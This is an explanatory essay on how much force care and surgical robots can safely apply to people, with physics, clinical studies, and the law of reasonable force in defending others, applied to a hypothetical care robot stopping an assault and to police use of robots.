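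Other machines can carry more. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) reports lifts of up to 96 kg, using weight plates because the researchers thought full lifts too risky for their participants. At a competition in a Beijing retirement community, a two-armed robot lifted an adult from a mock care bed and set him down on a seat, according to Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026). The company behind the robot gives its maximum load as 90 kg and says it is still a prototype.

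Hospitals have begun with an easier movement, sliding a patient sideways from one flat surface to another. Able Innovations (2026) announced that Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts had become the first in the United States to use its platform for this, with one staff member in charge. The flat platform supports the whole body, which avoids much of the difficulty of carrying someone on two arms. The company promises more comfort for patients and fewer injuries among staff, but its announcement includes no measurements of either.

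### The pressure under a 60 kg person

A 60 kg person weighs 60 × 9.81, or 589 N. If two robot arms share the load equally, each carries 294 N, more than twice ISO's limit of 140 N for sustained force on the chest. The pressure depends on the width of the arms:

| Support | Contact area of each arm | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 5 cm × 30 cm | 150 cm² | 1.96 N/cm² |
| Wide, 15 cm × 40 cm | 600 cm² | 0.49 N/cm² |

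Even the narrow arms exert less than a sixtieth of ISO's lowest pressure limit for the chest, 120 N/cm². So the lift exceeds one collision limit but is far below the other, and neither limit helps much in deciding whether the lift is safe.

The pressure at one spot can also be much higher than the average. If a quarter of one arm's load rests on 5 cm² of skin over the edge of a shoulder blade, the pressure there is nearly 15 N/cm², thirty times the average for the wide support. A designer can look for such spots before the robot lifts anyone. *Loop closure grasping* (2025) describes a rescue mannequin fitted with soft pressure sensors for this kind of measurement.

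Pressure too low to hurt can still injure if it lasts. Blood pressure in the skin's smallest vessels is roughly 0.4 N/cm², so both supports could squeeze some of them shut. Tissue tolerates this for the minute or two a transfer takes, but over hours it runs short of oxygen and a pressure sore can form. Strong compression over a bone can damage muscle sooner by deforming its cells. People with normal sensation and movement shift their weight before this happens, but a patient held by a robot may be unable to. The robot therefore needs to limit how long it presses as well as how hard, and it shouldn't keep someone in its arms while it waits for a corridor to clear.

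Shear, the sideways drag on the skin, increases when the support tilts. If the arms slope by 20°, about 100 N of the 294 N on each arm acts along the skin. Friction has to balance that force or the patient slides, but it also stretches the skin and the small vessels beneath it, and may tear an older person's thin skin. A slippery cover reduces the drag but makes sliding more likely, so keeping the support level is usually better than changing its grip. The robot should also lift the patient clear of the sheet before moving her sideways.

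### Dressing and washing

Dressing involves smaller forces, but the robot has less information about them. The sleeve hides the arm, and a slight bend of the elbow can snag the cloth without any change a camera could detect. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the force at the gripper from the robot's joint torques and smoothed the noisy readings.

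Hao and colleagues first trained the dressing robot in simulation on arms that kept still. It then dressed eight people aged 21 to 29 192 times while they moved their arms. The team used the recordings to retrain it, rewarding progress up the arm and penalising excessive force. They point out that an earlier method, which only ruled out movements likely to need a high force, doesn't always get the person dressed, so they needed both terms.

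In the final study, with 12 participants and 264 trials, the robot covered an average of 85 per cent of the arm's length. On a 60 cm arm, that leaves the sleeve 9 cm short of the shoulder. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports slightly better coverage, 88 per cent, and a success rate of 89 per cent over 252 trials with moving arms. Its participants also rated comfort, which mainly reflects contact force. Ratings can show whether a pull is too hard for the person being dressed, but they don't provide a limit in newtons for anyone else.

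Washing needs even less force. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) recorded how clinicians wash people. When they wiped gently, several readings were below 0.04 N, the least the sensors could detect. When a clinician used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the body. A robot with two arms therefore needs a different range of force for each, because a rule that made both equally gentle would let the patient roll. The people being washed moved a great deal, but the researchers had so far tried the robot only on a static mannequin.

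*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) tests simulated touching and scrubbing. It scores how steadily the robot keeps contact and compares its peak force with the Fraunhofer group's pain limits of 100 N for the forearm and 60 N for the abdomen. These limits are very high for washing someone, since three quarters of the Fraunhofer volunteers had already felt pain at 60 N on the abdominal muscle. The paper acknowledges that its measures are not clinically validated care scores.

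### Massage and ultrasound

A robot using an ultrasound probe sometimes has to keep its force well below the level that would hurt the patient. It has to press hard enough to keep the probe in contact through the gel, because any air gap blocks the sound and leaves a dark band in the image. But if it is imaging a vein, light pressure is enough to flatten the vein and spoil the image. Doctors press on veins deliberately to look for clots, since a healthy vein collapses under the probe and a blocked one doesn't.

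Breathing makes it hard to keep the force within the right range. Suppose the robot should press an ultrasound probe against the abdomen with 8 N, and the abdomen rises and falls by 1 cm around its middle position. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 500 N/m, the force varies between 3 and 13 N. At 2,000 N/m, it reaches 28 N as the patient breathes in, and the probe loses contact as she breathes out. The usual solution is to measure the force at the robot's wrist and move the probe in or out to keep it constant, while a separate controller guides the probe across the skin. The image provides a second check, because a dark band means poor contact even when the force reading looks right.

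Massage differs because some people want it to hurt a little. The onset of pain is then a poor limit on force, so the robot has to rely on what the client says. But the client can't feel whether the pressure is about to cause a bruise, and may find out only the next day. Whatever the client asks for, the robot should limit how often it goes over the same spot and avoid areas such as the throat and spine. It should also use less force over the ribs if the client has osteoporosis.

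The drag of a massage tool on the skin depends on oil as much as on force. If the tool presses with 40 N and the friction coefficient is 0.5, it drags on the skin with 20 N. With oil and a coefficient of 0.1, the drag falls to 4 N at the same pressing force. If the oil runs out during the massage, the force sensor behind the tool should detect the extra drag, and the robot should stop before the skin becomes sore.

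### Surgery

In robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console moves the instruments through hand controllers. On most earlier systems, surgeons couldn't feel what the instruments touched and had to judge force by watching the tissue stretch on a screen. Intuitive's da Vinci 5, launched in 2024, has sensors at the tips of some instruments that measure pushing and pulling forces. The hand controllers push back against the surgeon's fingers in proportion to those forces, with feedback set to low, medium or high.

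Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025), in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, analysed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, studied 13 patients with rectal cancer, all operated on by one surgeon. In both groups, tissue experienced less force when the feedback was stronger:

| Feedback | Chest operations, median force | Rectal operations, mean force while holding tissue aside |
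|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.79 N | 3.07 N |
| Low | 1.67 N | 2.58 N |
| Medium | 1.45 N | 2.03 N |
| High | 1.32 N | not used |

The surgeons chose the settings themselves, so those who preferred strong feedback may have been gentler anyway. In the rectal study, the operations without feedback were the surgeon's first three on the new machine, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

Laboratory evidence supports the effect more directly. Kneuertz and colleagues cite tests in which 28 surgeons worked on models and animal tissue with touch feedback off and on. With feedback on the high setting, peak force fell by 36 per cent when surgeons held tissue aside, 41 per cent when they dissected it and 55 per cent when they stitched. Intuitive funded that study, and at least one of Kneuertz's co-authors works for the company. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* cites a meta-analysis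 of 56 studies that also found lower average and peak forces with touch feedback.

Nobody has yet shown that patients recover better as a result. Ohio State University is following more than 250 patients to find out, as part of a wider collaboration with Intuitive. The safe force is also uncertain. Kneuertz and colleagues mention an experiment on dogs in which gripping with more than 2 N damaged the lung and liver, and note that medium or high feedback keeps the average force below 2 N. But the da Vinci figures don't include grip force, so the comparison doesn't show that the instruments were gentle enough.

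The peak forces are also hard to interpret. Nishi and colleagues report that the median peak on one instrument fell from 36 N without feedback to 10 N at the medium setting, but Kneuertz and colleagues say the same system doesn't quantify forces above 6.5 N. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the averages are more trustworthy than the peaks.

Surgery also requires a minimum amount of force. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* describes smoother jaws that damaged tissue less but let it slip more easily. Nishi and colleagues avoided the high setting because they thought such strong resistance might hinder the steady pull that keeps tissue taut for cutting.

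A more worrying sign came from the da Vinci 5's own 53-person clinical trial. Benson and Burstein's *Device Name* reports that more patients returned to hospital with vaginal bleeding than after surgery with the previous model. Intuitive's *Important safety information* now rules out the force-feedback needle driver for removing the womb or fibroids and recommends the version without feedback. Benson and Burstein give no cause, but surgeons who felt more resistance may have pulled their stitches too loosely. This is a guess, because the trial had no comparison group of its own, but it is a good reason to measure bleeding and healing as well as force.

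### Finding the right force for one person

Published limits can give a robot a ceiling, but it has to find the working force with the person it is touching. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Before contact, a clinician or carer sets a maximum force and a maximum duration for this person and task.
2. The robot announces what it is about to do and approaches slowly. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a close, rapid approach can startle people involuntarily.
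3. It begins well below the force it expects to need and increases it gradually, checking whether the task is progressing and how the person responds.
4. Once the task works, it stops increasing the force and asks whether the contact is comfortable.
5. It stops if the person says so, pulls away, stiffens or cries out, or if it reaches the maximum.

The rate of increase matters because the force keeps rising while the person and the robot react. If the robot responds one second after the first discomfort, a force rising at 5 N per second overshoots by 5 N, and one rising at 1 N per second overshoots by 1 N. An extra 5 N is minor in a lift but is more than half the force in the ultrasound example.

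A lift can also start gradually. The robot's arms can first take 300 N, about half the weight of a 60 kg patient, while the mattress carries the rest. The robot can then raise her 2 cm and pause, so that if she slips she lands on the bed.

*PrioriTouch* (2025) tested a robot on eight people. It wiped an arm and a leg on each person, who told it aloud when a contact was uncomfortable. Seven preferred the method that adapted to their preferences. None of the eight had a visible mobility limitation. The researchers had told them to keep still, so the study couldn't show how well the robot responds when someone pulls away.

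A patient who agrees to be washed hasn't agreed to every touch that follows, and may put up with pain out of politeness, so a robot should treat silence as a reason to ask again. It should also pause when she pulls away. The movement might be only a spasm or an itch, but the robot can't tell, and a needless pause does little harm. She also needs a way to say stop that she is able to use. If she can't move her hands to press a button, a spoken word or a turn of the head may work.

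How a robot should stop depends on the task. A dressing robot can slacken the sleeve, and an ultrasound robot can back the probe away. During a lift, freezing leaves the patient hanging and letting go drops her, so the robot has to lower her onto the nearest safe surface. The designer should plan a route that keeps a bed or chair beneath her for as much of the lift as possible. If she struggles, the robot should put her down rather than tighten its hold, because a tighter hold would be restraint.

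### People who cannot report pain

The procedure relies on the person answering honestly and in time, which people with severe dementia or nerve damage may be unable to do. Babies and sedated patients can't do it either, because babies cry from hunger as well as pain, and sedation can suppress a patient's response.

Nurses use observation scales to assess pain in people who can't describe it. The PAINAD scale for advanced dementia gives up to two points each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. A similar scale for young children includes crying and leg movements. A robot with a camera and microphone could detect some of these signs, but the scales require minutes of observation, and some people groan or grimace all day. The scales are therefore better suited to choosing a lower force for the next session than to stopping the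 current one. While the robot is learning what the patient tolerates, a carer who knows the patient's usual behaviour should be present, with a stop control within reach.

A relative or guardian may be able to consent to the task beforehand, but the patient's own reaction still matters. If a man with dementia pushes the robot's arm away while being washed, the robot should stop, even though his daughter agreed to the wash.

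A robot cannot rely on signs of pain to protect people who may not feel or show it. Someone with a spinal cord injury may lie on a fold of cloth for an hour without discomfort. If the injury is high enough, pressure below it can trigger a dangerous rise in blood pressure, which the person may notice only as a pounding headache. For such a person, or a heavily sedated patient, the robot needs conservative limits on pressure, shear and contact time from the start, and it must not press harder because the patient seems calm.

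Checking the skin afterwards can then substitute for the patient's own report. A nurse presses on any red patch, and if it doesn't turn pale, the tissue may already be injured. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where warmth, swelling or hardness may be better signs. Because the check comes too late to prevent an injury, the first sessions should be short, and the robot should hold the patient for longer only if her skin has recovered from the previous session.

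## Reasonable and excessive force against an attacker

If a patient struggles while a robot is lifting her, the robot should put her down. A visitor who is beating her may struggle in much the same way when the robot takes hold of his arm, but if it lets go at once, he may hit her again. Limits on contact force don't show which of the two the robot may hold, or for how long. The law on defending other people addresses those questions, although judges and legislators developed it for human defenders.

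### Defending someone under English law

Anyone in England and Wales may use reasonable force to prevent a crime, under section 3 of the *Criminal Law Act 1967*. People also have a separate right to defend themselves or others under the common law, which judges have developed case by case. In *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask whether any force was necessary, and then whether the amount was reasonable. A carer who sees a visitor slapping a resident may need to grab his wrist. If she hits him with a fire extinguisher instead, she is right that force is necessary but uses too much.

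A jury considers both questions on the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be. Under section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, even an unreasonable mistake counts in his favour, unless it came from voluntary drunkenness, though the jury may doubt that he held a far-fetched belief. Force that was disproportionate on the facts he believed is not reasonable. The Act gives more latitude to people who defend themselves at home against a suspected trespasser, but a visitor to a care home is usually there by invitation.

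Section 76 also allows for the pressure of the moment. Parliament took this from *Sigismund Palmer v The Queen*, a Jamaican murder appeal that the Privy Council decided in 1970. Lord Morris said that a person under attack can't "weigh to a nicety" how much force to use. If the person did only what they honestly and instinctively thought necessary, that is strong evidence that they acted reasonably. They don't have to wait for the first blow, and they have no duty to retreat, although the jury may consider whether they could have retreated.

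As a legal defence, self-defence either succeeds completely or fails. Private Lee Clegg, a British soldier in Northern Ireland, fired four shots at a stolen car in 1990. The trial judge accepted that the first three could have been defensive, but found that Clegg fired the fourth after the car had passed and the danger was over. The fourth shot killed a passenger, and in 1995 the House of Lords upheld his murder conviction. A court later acquitted him because of new forensic evidence, but the rule is still that lawful force becomes excessive if it continues after the threat has ended.

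Nobody can prosecute a robot, so an injured visitor would probably sue the care home or the manufacturer for compensation. The test for mistakes is stricter in a civil claim than in a criminal trial. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), which followed the police shooting of an unarmed man during a raid, the House of Lords confirmed that the defender's mistaken belief must be reasonable as well as honest. A care home could hardly meet that test if its robot's software classified a pat on the back as a punch and better software would have classified it correctly.

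### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for criminal law that states may adopt, change or ignore. Under the Code, a person may use force if he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against unlawful force on that occasion. He may use deadly force, which includes force he knows carries a substantial risk of serious injury, only against a threat of death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape. Even then, he must retreat instead if he knows he can do so in complete safety, though he generally need not retreat from his own home or workplace.

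To defend somebody else, he must meet three conditions:

- He would be entitled to use the same force if the threatened injury were to himself.
- On the facts as he believes them, the person he is protecting would be entitled to use it.
- He believes that he needs to intervene to protect that person.

The Code treats the defender as standing in for the victim, so he needn't be in danger himself. That makes it easier to apply to a robot than a rule based on the defender's own fear. The Code is less forgiving of careless mistakes than English criminal law, because a defender whose belief was negligent can still be guilty of an offence that requires only negligence.

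### Why police rules are a poor model for a care robot

Police officers need to use force for purposes other than defence, such as arresting someone who refuses to come with them. In England and Wales, section 117 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows an officer exercising a power under the Act to use reasonable force if necessary. StopWatch, a British group that campaigns on stop and search, notes that any touching counts as police force, including holding someone's arm to lead them to a car.

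Police officers also have the same rights of defence as everyone else. Hirsch (2024), in *When are police officers entitled to use force?*, observes that they may rely on these rights to avoid the strict limits of section 117. But a care home cannot rely on police powers to justify its robot's use of force.

A private citizen can arrest someone only if the offence is serious enough for a Crown Court trial, the arrest is necessary for a reason such as preventing injury, and it is impractical for a police officer to make it. A slap that causes no injury would normally be common assault, which is not serious enough. The CPS warns that force used in an arrest may itself be an assault, and that the person being arrested may be entitled to resist. A care home's robot might help stop the blows, but it shouldn't hold the visitor until the police arrive.

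American courts judge police use of force under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Memphis officer who had shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing a burglary. The Court ruled that police may not use deadly force merely to stop a suspect from escaping. They need good grounds to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and they should warn him first if they can.

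*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the Fourth Amendment test to all police force during arrests and stops. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long, which made an officer suspicious. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, other officers took Graham for a drunk, handcuffed him, pushed his face against a car and refused him orange juice. He suffered a broken foot. The Court sent the case back with instructions on how to judge the force, without deciding whether it was reasonable.

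A court must consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. It must judge the force from the position of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight, and allow for decisions made in a split second. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, from the US federal police training centres, explains that facts learned later can't justify force either. If the officer had learned the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, that wouldn't have justified the force used on him.

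The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned how far back a court should look when judging whether an officer's use of force was reasonable. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for the officer. All nine justices rejected that approach because earlier events, including any warnings, can change how a reasonable officer would understand the final moment. They did not decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself.

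The same problem could arise with a robot that rolls up to an angry man and blocks his way, because it may provoke a shove that its software then classifies as an attack. The robot's record of an incident should therefore begin well before the first contact.

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) go further than the American cases on some points. Officers should try non-violent means first as far as possible, keep force in proportion to the offence and the aim, minimise injury, and get medical help to anyone they hurt as soon as they can. The principles are not a treaty and were written for police, but a care robot could easily carry out the duty to get medical help.

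### The spring gun

The closest legal precedent for a robot that uses force by itself is a case about a shotgun trap. In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at their empty farmhouse in Iowa, tied a shotgun to a bed, wired its trigger to the bedroom door, and aimed it low to hit an intruder's legs. They posted no warning. Marvin Katko came in to steal old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the gun fired and destroyed part of his shin bone.

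Katko pleaded guilty to theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $30,000, which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court reasoned that an owner may not use a device to do what he couldn't lawfully do in person. If Edward Briney had been standing in the bedroom, he would have seen an unarmed man looking for jars and could not lawfully have shot him.

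The Model Penal Code permits a device to protect property if it is not designed to cause death or serious injury or known to create a substantial risk of either, if its use is reasonable in the circumstances, and if it is customary or the owner takes care to warn intruders about it. These conditions can allow a spiked fence but rule out a spring gun. English law has restricted spring guns since the nineteenth century, although the *Offences against the Person Act 1861* made an exception for those set inside a house at night to protect it.

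A robot can do some of what the absent owner would have done: look at who has come in, warn him, and stop when he backs away. But its designer still has to choose in advance what will trigger force and how strong it will be, without seeing the person the robot will use it on.

The rate of false alarms therefore matters a great deal. Suppose one visit in 10,000 to a care home involves an assault, and a robot's software detects every assault but also reports an assault in about one of every 1,000 harmless visits. Over 10,000 visits, it will report one real assault and about ten false ones. If the robot grabbed someone at every report, it would grab about ten innocent people for each attacker, even though the software is right about 99.9 per cent of visits.

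The Iowa court in *Katko* ruled that a device may not do what its owner couldn't do in person, but it didn't decide whether a device may do everything its owner could. A carer who seizes a visitor's wrist can let go if she notices him going limp or hears him choking. If a robot can't detect these signs, the same grip is more dangerous, and a court would have good reason to judge it more strictly.

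### When the attacker is fragile

In 1889 an 11-year-old boy in Wisconsin lightly kicked a 14-year-old classmate on the shin. The classmate had injured the same leg some weeks earlier, and after the kick it became badly infected. He permanently lost the use of it. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer is liable for all the harm he causes, even harm he couldn't have foreseen. Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule.

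English criminal courts apply a similar principle. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who then refused a blood transfusion that would probably have saved her life. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter because people who use violence must take their victims as they find them, including their religious beliefs.

The rule applies only to someone who has acted wrongly. If a carer's push was reasonable and the visitor unexpectedly broke his hip, she isn't responsible for the fracture. CPS likewise says that reasonable force can end in death, while unreasonable force may, by luck, cause only a minor injury. If the push was excessive, however, she is responsible for the broken hip as well as the bruise, even if a stronger man would have kept his balance.

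Whether force is reasonable depends partly on what the defender knows about the attacker's fragility. In a care home the attacker is often another resident, perhaps a woman of 85 with dementia who has mistaken her neighbour for a burglar. Force that would be moderate against a man of 30 could be grossly excessive against her. A manufacturer that sells robots to care homes should expect residents to have brittle bones, so its robot should treat everyone there as fragile unless it has good evidence that they aren't.

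### Fear, haste and a robot with no life to defend

A person who steps into a fight may be frightened, have less than a second to decide, and be the next to get hurt. Courts make allowances for all of this, but it is unclear how many of those allowances should apply to a machine.

Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, points out that American courts give police officers considerable leeway because human judgement suffers under stress and officers fear for their lives. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, so she asks whether force should count as reasonable in fewer situations when a robot uses it. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, point out that police policies assume the officer is at the scene and may be afraid, which is not true of someone controlling a robot from a distance.

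The argument for less force is that a robot that gets punched suffers only property damage, while punching back would injure a person. The robot can therefore take blows that a human defender would be entitled to stop. Since force is unnecessary when something milder would work, the robot should take those blows if doing so protects the victim.

Joh suggests that if courts treat robots merely as property, police robots should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. English law is slightly less strict because it permits reasonable force in defence of property, but breaking someone's wrist to save a camera would be very hard to justify. The sensible rule for a care robot is to let the attacker hit it.

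A robot's sturdiness does not protect the person it is defending. Under the Model Penal Code, the right to defend somebody depends on the threat to that person, not the threat to the defender. If a man is kicking a resident in the head, a robot that only withstands stray kicks does little to protect the resident.

The two arguments are compatible. The danger to the victim limits how much force anyone, person or robot, may use to protect him. How much force is necessary within that limit depends on the alternatives, and a robot that can't be hurt usually has more alternatives than a person does. It loses this advantage if it is too slow to reach the victim or too wide to fit in front of him.

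The allowance for hasty decisions is the hardest to extend to a robot. Lord Morris had in mind a person who must decide on the spot, whereas the company that set the robot's grip force did so months earlier, with time to test it. The software must still interpret the scene quickly, and it would be harsh to blame the designer for every misreading. But the designer knows the software will sometimes misread a scene and can choose responses that do little harm when it does.

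A calm robot can still make mistakes. The machine that killed a worker at the South Korean vegetable distribution centre had apparently misidentified him as a box. In a draft paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) argues that the rules on police force depend on judging whether someone intends to do harm and is capable of it, and that this judgement would be difficult to replicate in a machine.

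A robot's lack of fear is more useful when it gives people time to look carefully. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call to police in Chula Vista, California, reporting a man waving a gun. A police drone operator saw that the object was a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed.

### A visitor strikes an old man

In a hypothetical case, a 120 kg care robot with a wide wheeled base and two padded arms is in the lounge of a residential home. Four metres away, a man of about 40 is striking an 84-year-old resident seated in an armchair. The nearest member of staff is 30 seconds away.

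The robot can begin with a loud warning. Weak evidence is enough to justify a warning, because it involves no force and a false alarm causes only embarrassment. The robot should also ask what is happening, because the visitor may be slapping the old man's back to dislodge a piece of food. "Stop hitting him. Is he choking?" takes about two seconds to say and covers both possibilities. If the visitor stops, the robot only needs to stay nearby until somebody comes.

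The robot should call for help as it gives the warning. The call can include live video, so that someone who knows the residents can judge the scene and tell the robot to back off. Calling is always proportionate, but it won't protect the old man in the half minute before anyone arrives, when he could be hit 30 times at one blow a second.

If the blows continue, the robot can move between the two men. At 1 m/s it needs four seconds to get there. It should approach from the side, because driving straight at the armchair could crush the old man's legs. It should also stop before touching either man, because standing in the way uses no force as long as there is no contact. If the robot blocks the only way out, it is detaining the visitor, so it has to leave him a clear path to the door.

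The visitor may now hit the robot. It should respond only by holding its position, and its padding should be thick enough to protect his knuckles. It should move aside once the visitor steps back, a member of staff takes over, or someone explains that the old man is choking. In that last case, delay could be fatal because the robot would be blocking the old man's first aid.

The robot needs to hold the visitor's arm only if the visitor reaches round the robot and keeps hitting. A few punches can fracture an 84-year-old's skull or cause bleeding in his brain, so a brief hold that risks bruising the visitor's forearm is proportionate. A light slap that is already over would not justify a hold. Asking the operator to approve the hold would be safer, if she can answer before the next blow.

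The robot should hold one forearm, without twisting it or pinning it against anything, and let the arm move as long as it doesn't reach the old man. A force limit for the skin and muscle under the gripper doesn't cover the joints further up the arm, so the robot also has to limit the force on those. A sideways force of 100 N at the wrist, about 0.55 m from the shoulder, puts a torque of 55 Nm on the shoulder.

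The visitor's own movement can add much more force. If he weighs 80 kg and throws himself backwards at 1 m/s, he has 40 J of kinetic energy. A grip that stops him within 5 cm pulls on his arm with an average of 800 N. If the grip slips at 100 N instead, it takes 40 cm to stop him, by which time he has probably pulled free. That is acceptable, because he is moving away from his victim, which is the purpose of the grip.

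Deciding when to let go is harder. A sudden pull may mean that the visitor wants to leave or that he is drawing back his fist to punch again, and the robot may not be able to tell which. It should release him in either case, since it can step between the men again. It should also let go if he goes limp, starts to fall, or says he is in pain or can't breathe. A timer should end the hold after a few seconds even if none of this happens, and the robot should take hold again only if he resumes the attack.

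Holding the visitor can be milder than pushing him away, even though it lasts longer, because the robot can loosen its grip but can't undo a push once he has lost his balance. A push is rarely necessary if the robot can stand between the men or hold the visitor's arm. It is easier to justify if the visitor has a knife, because he could kill the old man within seconds, and even a serious risk of injury to the visitor may be proportionate.

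### A gentle push and a hard floor

A push can be well within ISO's contact limits and still knock somebody over. Take the 80 kg visitor, standing with his centre of mass 8 cm in front of the back of his heels. If the robot pushes steadily on his chest, 1.3 m above the floor, he starts to tip when the force exceeds

80 × 9.81 × 0.08 / 1.3 = 48 N

This is about a third of ISO's 140 N limit for sustained force on the chest. A brief push at the 280 N limit is worse, because if it lasts a fifth of a second it can send him backwards at 0.7 m/s. He can keep his balance without taking a step only up to about 0.25 m/s. A healthy man will usually step back and recover, but the attacker may be drunk or have a footstool behind him.

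A head that drops freely from 1.6 m reaches the floor at

√(2 × 9.81 × 1.6) = 5.6 m/s

That is more than twice the highest speed at which DLR let its lightweight arm strike volunteers, and it gives the head five times as much energy as it would have at DLR's speed. If a hard floor stops the head within 1 cm, its average deceleration is 160 g and its Head Injury Criterion score exceeds 1,100, above the usual critical values in crash-test rules. A person who bends his knees or puts out a hand lands more slowly, while one who topples stiffly can land faster.

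Contact limits apply only to the place where the robot touches the body, so they don't account for how a person lands after a push. To judge whether a push is proportionate, the designer has to consider the likely landing. A push is much less dangerous if the attacker lands on a sofa than on a tiled floor, and at the top of a staircase it could amount to deadly force. If the robot can't tell what is behind the attacker, it should push him only to stop an attack that could kill.

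### Deaths under restraint

A hold avoids the fall, but restraint can also kill. In their 2024 investigation *Lethal Restraint*, the Associated Press and its partners counted 1,036 people in the United States who died between 2012 and 2021 after police used force that isn't supposed to be lethal, including physical holds, blows and stun guns. Medical officials cited the police as causing or contributing to about half of the deaths. Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers, and that some of them had physical vulnerabilities nobody knew about.

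The count shows that a method called "less lethal" isn't necessarily safe. It doesn't show how risky any one hold is, because police restrain a very large number of people and nobody knows exactly how many. Drugs, heart disease or a fight before the arrest may have contributed to some of the deaths.

Doctors disagree most about prone restraint, in which officers hold a person face down, sometimes with a knee or body weight on the back. Chan, Vilke and colleagues (1997) had 15 healthy men exercise and then lie face down with their wrists and ankles tied together behind them. The men's lungs worked somewhat less well, but their blood oxygen didn't fall to a dangerous level. In later tests, the same group placed weights of 11 and 23 kg on volunteers' backs and got similar results.

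Hall and colleagues (2012) followed more than 1,000 consecutive uses of force by police in Canada. They recorded one sudden death, and that person was not lying face down. Researchers who doubt that lying face down is itself deadly rely on findings like these.

The cardiologist Alon Steinberg (2021) argues that the laboratory studies missed the conditions that kill people. A long struggle makes the blood acidic, and the body corrects this by breathing hard. Lying face down under someone's weight restricts breathing and can reduce the flow of blood back to the heart, which may then stop even though the person's oxygen never fell very low. Volunteers who are rested, calm and free to end the experiment wouldn't be in that state.

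Steinberg's explanation fits the circumstances of many deaths, though researchers can't ethically test it by recreating those circumstances. The Canadian data are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even if all 1,000 people had been face down and each had a 1 in 2,000 risk of dying, there would probably have been no deaths.

For years, some American doctors attributed deaths like these to "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation. In 2023, the National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing the term, and the American College of Emergency Physicians withdrew its 2009 paper supporting it. The US Department of Justice had already told police in 1995 to get people off their stomachs as soon as they were handcuffed.

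A care robot has no good reason to hold anyone face down or press on their back or chest, so a designer can rule these out without waiting for doctors to agree. ISO's 140 N limit for the chest would not prevent the danger. That is about the weight of 14 kg, which is within the range the researchers placed on rested volunteers, but nobody has shown that it is safe for someone who is exhausted.

The robot's controller could make a bad hold worse. A person who can't breathe will twist and push to free his chest, and the sensors may register this as resistance. If the controller responds by tightening the grip, the robot will squeeze hardest when he most needs air. The maximum force therefore has to stay the same however much he struggles, and the timer has to keep running.

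## Whether robots should be allowed to use force on people

The care robot and the violent visitor are hypothetical, but American police have used robots against people since at least 2014. In the cases below, a person decided to use force and used a robot to apply it. People disagree about whether robots should ever make that decision, and about whether police should be allowed to use force by remote control at all.

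### What police and schools have done

In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a building. When negotiations broke down, the police chief, David Brown, decided to use a bomb-disposal robot to kill him. Officers attached a pound (about 450 g) of plastic explosive to the robot, drove it up to Johnson by remote control and set off the charge. According to Joh's *Policing Police Robots*, this was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The police made every decision and knew whom they were trying to kill, unlike the Brineys, whose spring gun fired at whoever opened the door.

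In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police kill with robots in extreme emergencies. Senior officers would have made the decision, and an operator would have controlled the robot. The board reversed its vote about a week later, after a public outcry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned of mission creep, in which police acquire equipment for rare emergencies and end up using it casually. Oakland police had also sought permission and then backed down.

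Police have used remote-controlled robots for milder force too. Welinder's *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* describes how Albuquerque police sent a robot into a motel room in 2014 to release a chemical irritant, which made an armed man surrender. In 2016 sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a barricaded man, as Isaacs and colleagues note. In June 2026 deputies in Sacramento County flew a drone into a garage and pulled a knife out of a suspect's hand with a magnet. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* reports that the man was apparently unconscious, so the video doesn't show whether the magnet would work on someone gripping the knife.

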